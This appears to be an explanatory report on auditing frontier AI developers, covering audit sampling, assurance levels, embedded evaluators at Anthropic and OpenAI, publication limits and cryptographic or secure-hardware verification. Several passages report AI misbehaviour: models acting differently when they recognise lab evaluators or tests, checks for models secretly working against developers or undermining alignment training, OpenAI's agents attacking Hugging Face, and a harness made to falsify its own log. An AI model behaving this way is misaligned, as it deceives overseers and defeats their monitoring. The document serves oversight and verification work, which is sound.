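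Sampling is much better at revealing sloppy habits than a single dangerous act. If the access log and the approvals are both electronic, the auditor can have a program compare all 20,000 accesses with the approvals, which avoids most of this problem. A sample is then useful for questions that a person must judge, such as whether the second approver read the request or clicked "approve" within two seconds.

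These calculations assume that the log is complete and that the auditor, not the company, picks the sample. If someone copied the weights without leaving a trace in the log, even checking every entry would not reveal the copy.

| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The system enforces the rule, and all 59 accesses had two valid approvals | Complied (unqualified) |
| The system enforces the rule except during outages, and one access in the sample got its second approval an hour late | Complied, with a stated exception (qualified) |
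| Any administrator can open the weights alone, and 9 of the 59 accesses had one approval or none | Did not comply (adverse) |
| The company kept logs for only four of the twelve months | No opinion on the year (disclaimer) |

The late approval is the hardest case. The framework used the word "every", so the company broke its rule, and California's attorney general could in principle treat that as a violation of SB 53. An auditor in Illinois would have to decide whether the company "substantially complied" and whether the deviation was material. One violation in 59 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 8%, so the auditor should look further before calling it an isolated lapse. To tolerate one violation and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the auditor needs a sample of 93 and has to choose that size before testing begins.

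A company might withhold its logs because it prefers a disclaimer to an adverse opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, with arbitration if the company disagrees.

None of these verdicts would show that two approvals are enough to protect the weights. If both approvers work for the manager who wants access, they may never refuse, and the company could still get an unqualified opinion.

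### Four assurance levels

An auditor could check the two-person rule much more or less thoroughly than in this example. Brundage and colleagues grade thoroughness with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the auditor would probably read the procedure and accept a manager's signed statement that staff follow it. The sampling in the example is roughly AAL-2. At AAL-3, auditors would monitor access continuously, and at AAL-4 they would rely on the log only if the company could show that nobody had altered it.

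| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; company statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of a model's inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
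| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything in the models, including weights and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

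Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

In the paper's examples, an auditor at AAL-1 might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Accountants call this limited assurance. At AAL-2, the auditor might report having reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its procedure for approving the release. An AAL-1 audit can rarely support such a finding about adherence, because it covers one system and relies on what the company says about its procedures. A compliance audit therefore needs something close to AAL-2.

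In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and thought it could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect their secrets. They counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

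They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. If serious investment began soon, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, although they were uncertain about both dates. The main obstacle is that auditors at the higher levels must establish that the company has left out nothing important, whereas at the lower levels they analyse what it gives them. For example, an employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and it is very hard to prove that nobody did. Auditors would also need to notice important changes as they happen, and to see highly sensitive material without creating a new way for it to leak. Researchers have shown that an outsider can test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but so far only with small models that no customer uses.

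The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate about the system it examined but give a false picture of the company. A developer may have research versions, customised versions and internal tools with wider permissions than its public product, and the auditor may see only the version that behaves best. For example, an audit of Anthropic's public chatbot in late 2025 could have found the bioweapon filters working perfectly while they were switched off on the contractors' platforms.

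Like a safety case, an accurate audit can go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and that a certificate lapse or drop to a lower grade when any of those conditions changes. Nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a lapse or downgrade. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time recertifying systems after trivial updates.

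### What the Frontier Model Forum covers

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, describes something narrower than a full compliance audit. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out three purposes for which members bring in outsiders.

**Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. Outsiders might rerun a test, consider whether it measures the right thing, or examine the reasoning from the results to the release decision. In its reviews of Anthropic's arguments, METR mostly examined the reasoning. Rerunning a test requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and even then the model may answer the same question differently.

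In **robustness** work, outsiders use their own methods, which may include trying to get past the safeguards. Reaching the developer's conclusion by a different method provides stronger evidence than repeating the same test. The Forum would also let a company's own employees do some of this work if they are sufficiently independent of the testing team, which is surprising in a report on third parties.

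**Supplementation** means lending the company expertise, for instance by designing a biology test that its staff could not write. This may make the model safer, but it is not a check on the company.

Of the assessments described in the Forum's report, confirmation comes closest to a compliance audit, because outside assessors may examine whether tests met the company's internal requirements. But frameworks also contain promises about security, reporting and when to stop, and the report excludes broader auditing practices and assessments of regulatory compliance. A developer could commission every kind of assessment in the report without anyone checking who accesses the model weights.

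### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Businesses that buy AI agents can already ask for a more standardised audit, though it covers the agent and its vendor. In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' body that governs SOC 2, announced a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

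SOC 2 covers a vendor's general controls, while AIUC-1 covers risks specific to agents, such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. AIUC helps the vendor find and fix gaps, then attacks the agent to see how it behaves. The auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between yearly audits, which is more often than even Homewood and colleagues' comprehensive option would require.

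A certificate's scope can be narrow. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to look closely at the controls on safety and society, some of which a vendor can satisfy with documents alone. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, which creates a conflict of interest.

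For frontier safety, the more basic limit is that AIUC-1 applies to an agent in use. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine, which makes software for corporate finance departments, announced in November that its platform was the first of its kind to earn the certification. The certification gives BlackLine's customers some evidence about how its agents handle their data, but none about whether the company that trained the underlying model tested it for bioweapons risk, protected its weights or kept any other promise in its safety framework. An auditor of a frontier developer could still adopt AIUC-1's quarterly retests.

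### Objections

Audits are expensive. Besides the auditors' fees, a company has to pay for the time engineers spend finding records and giving interviews, and for lawyers to check what it hands over. Some of these costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company appoint one person to deal with the auditors and review itself first, so that it doesn't pay outsiders to find problems it could have found alone.

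This objection is weak for the largest developers, since a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost them a tiny fraction of their annual revenue. Delay is a more serious problem for them, because a few weeks can matter a great deal to a developer racing a competitor. This is one reason they may prefer yearly audits to audits before each release.

**Auditors could leak secrets.** Someone who reviews a company's security learns where it is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count isn't limited to auditors, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many outsiders had access.

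The usual precautions are to make auditors read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, divide the material among them so that nobody sees everything, and record which files each one opens. Banks and cloud companies already let private firms review their security in this way. Anthropic holds an external certificate for information security, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. Either company would therefore struggle to argue that no outsider can safely see how it protects its weights. The objection is stronger against AAL-3 and AAL-4, where auditors would need access to the weights themselves.

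**Audits turn into box-ticking.** Once a company knows what the auditor will count, it can improve the count without improving anything else. Financial auditing still has this problem after more than a century of practice. Brundage and colleagues note that the American body that inspects auditors has repeatedly criticised auditors for following procedures so closely that they risk missing wider problems. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns readers of a SOC 2 report to examine its scope, the rigour of the testing and the findings before relying on its conclusions. KPMG sells auditors' judgement, so it has a reason to stress the limits of automated checks, but the advice is sound.

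The proposed remedy is to give auditors more freedom. Security testers go beyond a checklist and try to break in, often succeeding by combining several small weaknesses that would each have passed inspection. Brundage and colleagues would let frontier auditors choose their own methods and widen the audit's scope when they find something worrying. This conflicts somewhat with fixing the criteria in advance, because the more auditors improvise, the harder it is to compare companies' results. A reasonable compromise would be to fix what counts as a breach and let auditors decide how to look for one.

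**A clean audit of a weak framework is misleading.** A company that promises little can pass easily, and readers may take the result as evidence that its models are safe. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with a similar misunderstanding, the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud.

Brundage and colleagues respond that auditors should also compare a company's practices with the law and industry best practice. They acknowledge that confirming a claim such as "we thought about safety" has little value. Homewood and colleagues would leave adequacy to a separate review, which separates it from compliance but lets a company commission only the easier review. The broader audit is better for the public if auditors can agree on best practice. At present they would often have to rely on their own opinion, and a company that disliked the result could fairly question the basis for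 the standard.

Homewood and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to identify any commitments that are too vague to check. OpenAI's statement that it "may" seek outside advice would be one. Listing these commitments in the published summary would show readers how much of the framework a clean result covered.

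## Are the outside checkers independent, and do they see enough?

An audit with excellent criteria can still mislead if the company chose a friendly auditor, withheld important records or cut findings from the report. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both invited outside evaluators to work in their offices. The terms of those visits are good evidence of how much scrutiny a frontier developer will accept voluntarily.

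On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that they host outside evaluators who could confirm the slowdown, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

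### The autumn 2026 programmes

Anthropic started with Accenture, a consulting firm that will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, named METR and SecureBio as further evaluators and mentioned early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

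Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, desks and internal tools. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to a Ukrainian account of the terms (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments at length:

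- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. A second project, on the monitors themselves, has only preliminary agreement.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
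- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to consultancy than to an audit. The other three will examine how models behave and how well OpenAI would catch bad behaviour. As OpenAI describes them, none of the four assignments is a compliance review. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to have a broader role, which includes verifying that it is keeping its safety commitments.

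Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms each organization worked under. Both had less access than METR did at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, since October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
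| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training checkpoints, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
| What the company can cut | Information in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
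| What the evaluator can say about the cuts | Whether it thinks they are justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

### Who chooses and pays

The companies chose all of these evaluators. Each member of Transluce's team also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Those are sensible reasons to deny someone access to an unreleased model, but a company could also use them to exclude a persistent critic.

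According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. Some decline the money. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace.

These rules deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, but not with an evaluator's desire to be invited back, which is a problem even when the evaluator is unpaid. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but have not finalised the details. Transluce could therefore lose that access, which it values more than a fee, if it publishes a harsh report in January.

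Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is presumably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so alarming news about the leading models could hurt its sales. Goodfire has a different complication. According to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down.

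Sharing an office with a company's staff may also make auditors less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

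Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because although bank examiners also risk becoming too friendly with the people they oversee, they work for the regulator, and the bank can't choose or remove them.

### The accord's missing definition

Under the White House accord of September 2026, each signatory must hire an external auditor or evaluator by the end of the year, but the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A developer might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the serious risks.

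Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from the qualifications and quality reviews the article recommends. The article's description of the gap is still accurate.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, a claim he considers plausible. The accord asks for checks that controls operate as intended, and Apollo's work on detection and METR's proposed second project come fairly close to that. Transluce's review concerns the quality of OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire's job is mostly to help OpenAI's researchers. Without a definition to apply, nobody can say whether these projects together amount to the promised audit.

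### What evaluators may see

The new programmes look generous compared with earlier reviews. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be dangerous, to find out whether an attacker could push it past the "High" thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR initially saw a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from tests of a different model. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

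METR also asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it had pre-registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Without the thresholds, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI applied its original ones or changed them.

Evaluators now want to see training as well as finished models, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, reports how they would use this access. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, said evaluators could compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, to find when a worrying behaviour appeared. They could also inspect what the training rewarded and check a company's claims against its logs. Alexander Meinke,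 Apollo's head of research, wants companies to be able to say whether a model ever tried to undermine its own alignment training. He said the public currently has to rely on companies to look carefully and report truthfully.

Working on site does not guarantee this kind of access. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which is valuable because readers can see from the refusals where Transluce thought the answers might be.

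Several critics care more about access to people than about access to documents. Chiodo argues that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell evaluators what they are missing. But only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, she said, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make an engineer hesitate to raise a complaint about management.

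OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Models may also behave slightly differently with evaluators embedded in an AI lab than with the public. In August Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be. When the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. Embedded evaluators should therefore run some tests while posing as ordinary customers.

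### The Apollo dispute

By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much Apollo would see. OpenAI had asked it to assess four claims in two stages:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

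In its announcement, OpenAI promised that the first stage would include access to selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring records, and researchers who could explain them. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

Meinke then wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this was a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had acted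 on safety and not just talked about it. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the four claims.

Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have meant to widen the access later, and the announcement described two stages. But Meinke was talking about the full scope, and Chen does not say in the quoted reply what else Apollo would eventually get. If Meinke is right, the plan cannot work, because access to one part of one model's training would reveal nothing about what models did during internal use, which is the third claim. At most, it might show whether that part of training rewarded bad behaviour. Such limited access is also hard to reconcile with the announcement's promise of "models" in the plural, although the word "selected" left the choice to OpenAI.

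As of 5 December the talks were continuing, so the access could still grow.

The public could follow this argument only because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the agreement's own terms were confidential. An evaluator bound by those terms might have had to accept the narrower job quietly or decline it without saying why.

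### What evaluators may publish

Those 2025 contracts also required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy. METR changed none of the conclusions in its review of the gpt-oss tests, but OpenAI made it remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The comparison concerned METR's request for clear thresholds, the point on which METR was least satisfied.

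In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with private negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

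The companies feared that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to rivals, according to those sources. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since the companies compete and an evaluator may learn how one of them trains its models. But another source told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

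According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic published its terms for METR, under which Anthropic cannot veto publication. METR is an established partner, so a newer evaluator may have to accept less favourable terms.

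The first large test of METR's new position was its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

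This is a better reason to redact than avoiding embarrassment, because publishing a method that really would speed up every competitor could increase the risk METR was assessing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. The public now has to trust METR rather than Anthropic, which is an improvement, but it still can't check the evidence.

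METR was able to disclose that the redactions existed and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from the post, which is much broader than the narrow, preset categories in Anthropic's October announcement. The assessment may have run under separate terms, but if it didn't, the categories are less narrow than they sound.

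OpenAI's terms also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless Apollo establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This may work better than it sounds, because a company can later be caught lying in a formal statement but not in an employee's informal remark.

The restriction on Transluce is harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about it, even though this is the kind of model behind the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will send its complete findings, and can take complaints, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Campaigners note in *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

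Evaluators sometimes have to wait before publishing as well. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers also allow time to fix software flaws, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. That reason doesn't apply to a finding that a company broke its own rules, since nobody can exploit it, and the public would lose something if the company could correct the problem before the finding was published.

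### Whether the company has to act

Developers usually don't have to follow an outside checker's recommendations. OpenAI's record on gpt-oss is respectable. It was free to reject all 17 of METR's recommendations, but it adopted nine and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six most urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear thresholds.

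The best evidence on how often companies respond is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and the researchers classed 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

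Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

A response counted only if the company took a specific measure, such as adding a safeguard or changing the model, and publicly credited the finding. The 86% therefore includes any warnings that companies acted on without saying so, and any about flaws they had already found themselves. The share they ignored is probably lower, perhaps much lower, but outsiders cannot work out what it is. Unannounced fixes are nearly as bad for verification as ignored warnings, because outsiders cannot test them.

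Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. For a safety framework, such a procedure might give the company 30 days to answer each finding in writing. The company would have to fix the problem, dispute the evidence, or accept the risk and name the executive who accepted it, though it could still choose badly. The evaluator would then check any fix.

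### Remedies

Desai favours accreditation of auditors, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews. Accreditation would keep out incompetent auditors and make reports easier to compare, but a company could still pick the most lenient accredited firm. An accreditor also needs a standard to apply, and Krywko notes that none exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer entails. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, makes a start on auditors' working conditions, and Transluce will use it to report the terms of its pilot.

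If developers paid into a common fund that hired the evaluators, an evaluator's next fee would depend less on writing a pleasing report. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Its own planned $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, would pay for up to 200 audits a year at the second assurance level if the rough estimate of $1 million each is right. The obstacle is therefore who controls the fund, not a lack of money. An industry body might quietly stop hiring its harshest critics. Public funding avoids that but is exposed to budget cuts and changes of government, and OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models anyway.

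Having someone else assign the auditor does more for independence, because the company can no longer look for a favourable one. The European Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The main constraint is a shortage of qualified people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and few people outside the companies have those skills. METR already appears in both companies' programmes. Strict rules against auditors working for rivals would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse.

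The fourth remedy is a legal right to publish. A statute could void any contract term that stops an evaluator from stating its conclusions, describing its access or saying that the company withheld evidence. METR and Apollo have negotiated much of this for themselves, but a company can offer the next evaluator less. For this reason, the evaluators who spoke to TechCrunch in September wanted the details set, ideally in law. Redactions would still cause disputes, which Edwards expects to be political and commercial rather than technical. A neutral referee with access to the full report could at least decide whether a removed passage was a trade secret.

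These remedies solve different problems, so the choice between them depends on which failure is most likely. The Apollo dispute suggests that narrow access is the most pressing failure. An assigned auditor with a legal right to records would fix that, but accreditation or a change in who pays would not. Illinois is well placed to try this because its law will already give auditors that right. The developer still picks the auditor, but legislators have until 2028 to change that.

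## How could a claim be checked without taking the developer's word?

Even an auditor with a legal right to a company's records usually has to rely on the company to find them. The auditor can check whether the documents agree with one another, but consistent documents can still omit events or describe ones that never happened.

### The completeness problem

The sampling calculation for the two-approval rule assumed a complete access log. Suppose that 200 of 20,000 accesses to the weights broke the rule and that none of the 200 appears in the log. The chance of finding a violation by sampling the log is then zero, however large the sample. Even an auditor who checked all 19,800 entries would find two valid approvals for each.

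*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. The proof concerns AI agents, but the reasoning applies equally to companies. If a firm's agent sends two emails, both with a manager's approval, its log looks the same as if it had also sent a third without approval and left that one out. An auditor who sees only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases on the claim that every email was approved. "Supported" would be wrong if the third email exists and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

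Proving a breach is easier than proving compliance. If the list of approvals is complete, one authenticated email without an approval contradicts the claim that a manager approves every email. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that rules out unrecorded violations. A mail gateway's log would be enough if every message has to pass through the gateway and someone other than the audited team runs it.

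Signing a log does not show that it was accurate when written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) experimented with harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent and records what the agent did. They made one harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness sealed each record with a hash chain, which reveals later changes. All 28 records passed verification because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

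A second log, kept outside the harness, worked much better. By comparing the two logs on another set of runs, Dai and colleagues caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In a similar test, people who had only the harness's record spotted 37% of the alterations. Omissions can also be unintentional. On 19 of 28 runs, one widely used harness, unmodified, left out tool calls that the model had made, and the records gave no sign that anything was missing.

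For a frontier developer, a second record could come from an outside laboratory that runs its tests or a cloud provider that bills it for computing time. Some of the largest cloud providers also invest in the developers they serve, but they still have a reason to bill accurately.

### Fixing a plan in advance

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, a file with one comma changed produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. A company can therefore publish the hash of a test plan while keeping the plan secret. When it later shows someone the plan, that person can compute the hash and see whether it matches. Cryptographers call this a commitment. (If the plan is short enough to guess, the company should add some random characters first, or outsiders could try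 likely thresholds until one matched.)

In 2025, OpenAI told METR that it had pre-registered its thresholds for gpt-oss, but it did not share them. It could have made a cryptographic commitment by publishing a hash of the thresholds at the time, which would have taken almost no effort. OpenAI could then have shown METR the thresholds privately a year later, and METR could have checked them against the hash to confirm that they were the originals.

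Some researchers already record their rules or models before they see the results. For one experiment in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the researchers committed the rules to their code repository 18 seconds before starting the run. The results file identifies the version of the rules that the run used. In two of the three studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), the researchers committed hashes of every model version they planned to score before they opened the sealed test data. A sceptic would want an outside party to hold such hashes too, because anyone who controls a repository can usually set the dates in it.

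A tamper-evident log extends the idea to a series of events. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so a change to an old entry alters every later hash. The company could rebuild the whole chain to hide such a change, unless an outsider holds a recent hash that would no longer match.

Neither tool ensures that entries are true or that every event is entered. A company could also record hashes of several different plans and later reveal only the convenient one. An auditor who sees ten unexplained hashes from the same month should ask for all ten plans.

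### Running the test in secure hardware

A commitment cannot establish that a particular test ran on a particular model. For that, an auditor can use a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. The process has five steps:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
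2. When the enclave starts, the machine hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the list of hashes. The signed list is called an attestation.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software that the auditor trusts. The auditor also supplies a random number for the chip to sign, which rules out an old attestation.
4. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions. Neither can read the other's files.
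5. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose publishing the signed statement in a public log, so that customers can later check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. Running a small Llama model inside an enclave on ordinary processors cost their prototype $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip outside an enclave.

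Newer chips have removed most of that slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that the protection slowed well-configured models by about 1–3% when answering requests and by 10–13% during training. Poor configuration raised the slowdown to 30–40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured the slowdown but did not test whether the protection works.

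In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* a pilot with a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluators used private questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, which no model had ever processed. Google could not read the questions, and the evaluators could not copy the model's weights. A similar pilot in 2024 had used five rows of data and GPT-2, which was already outdated. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing cost.

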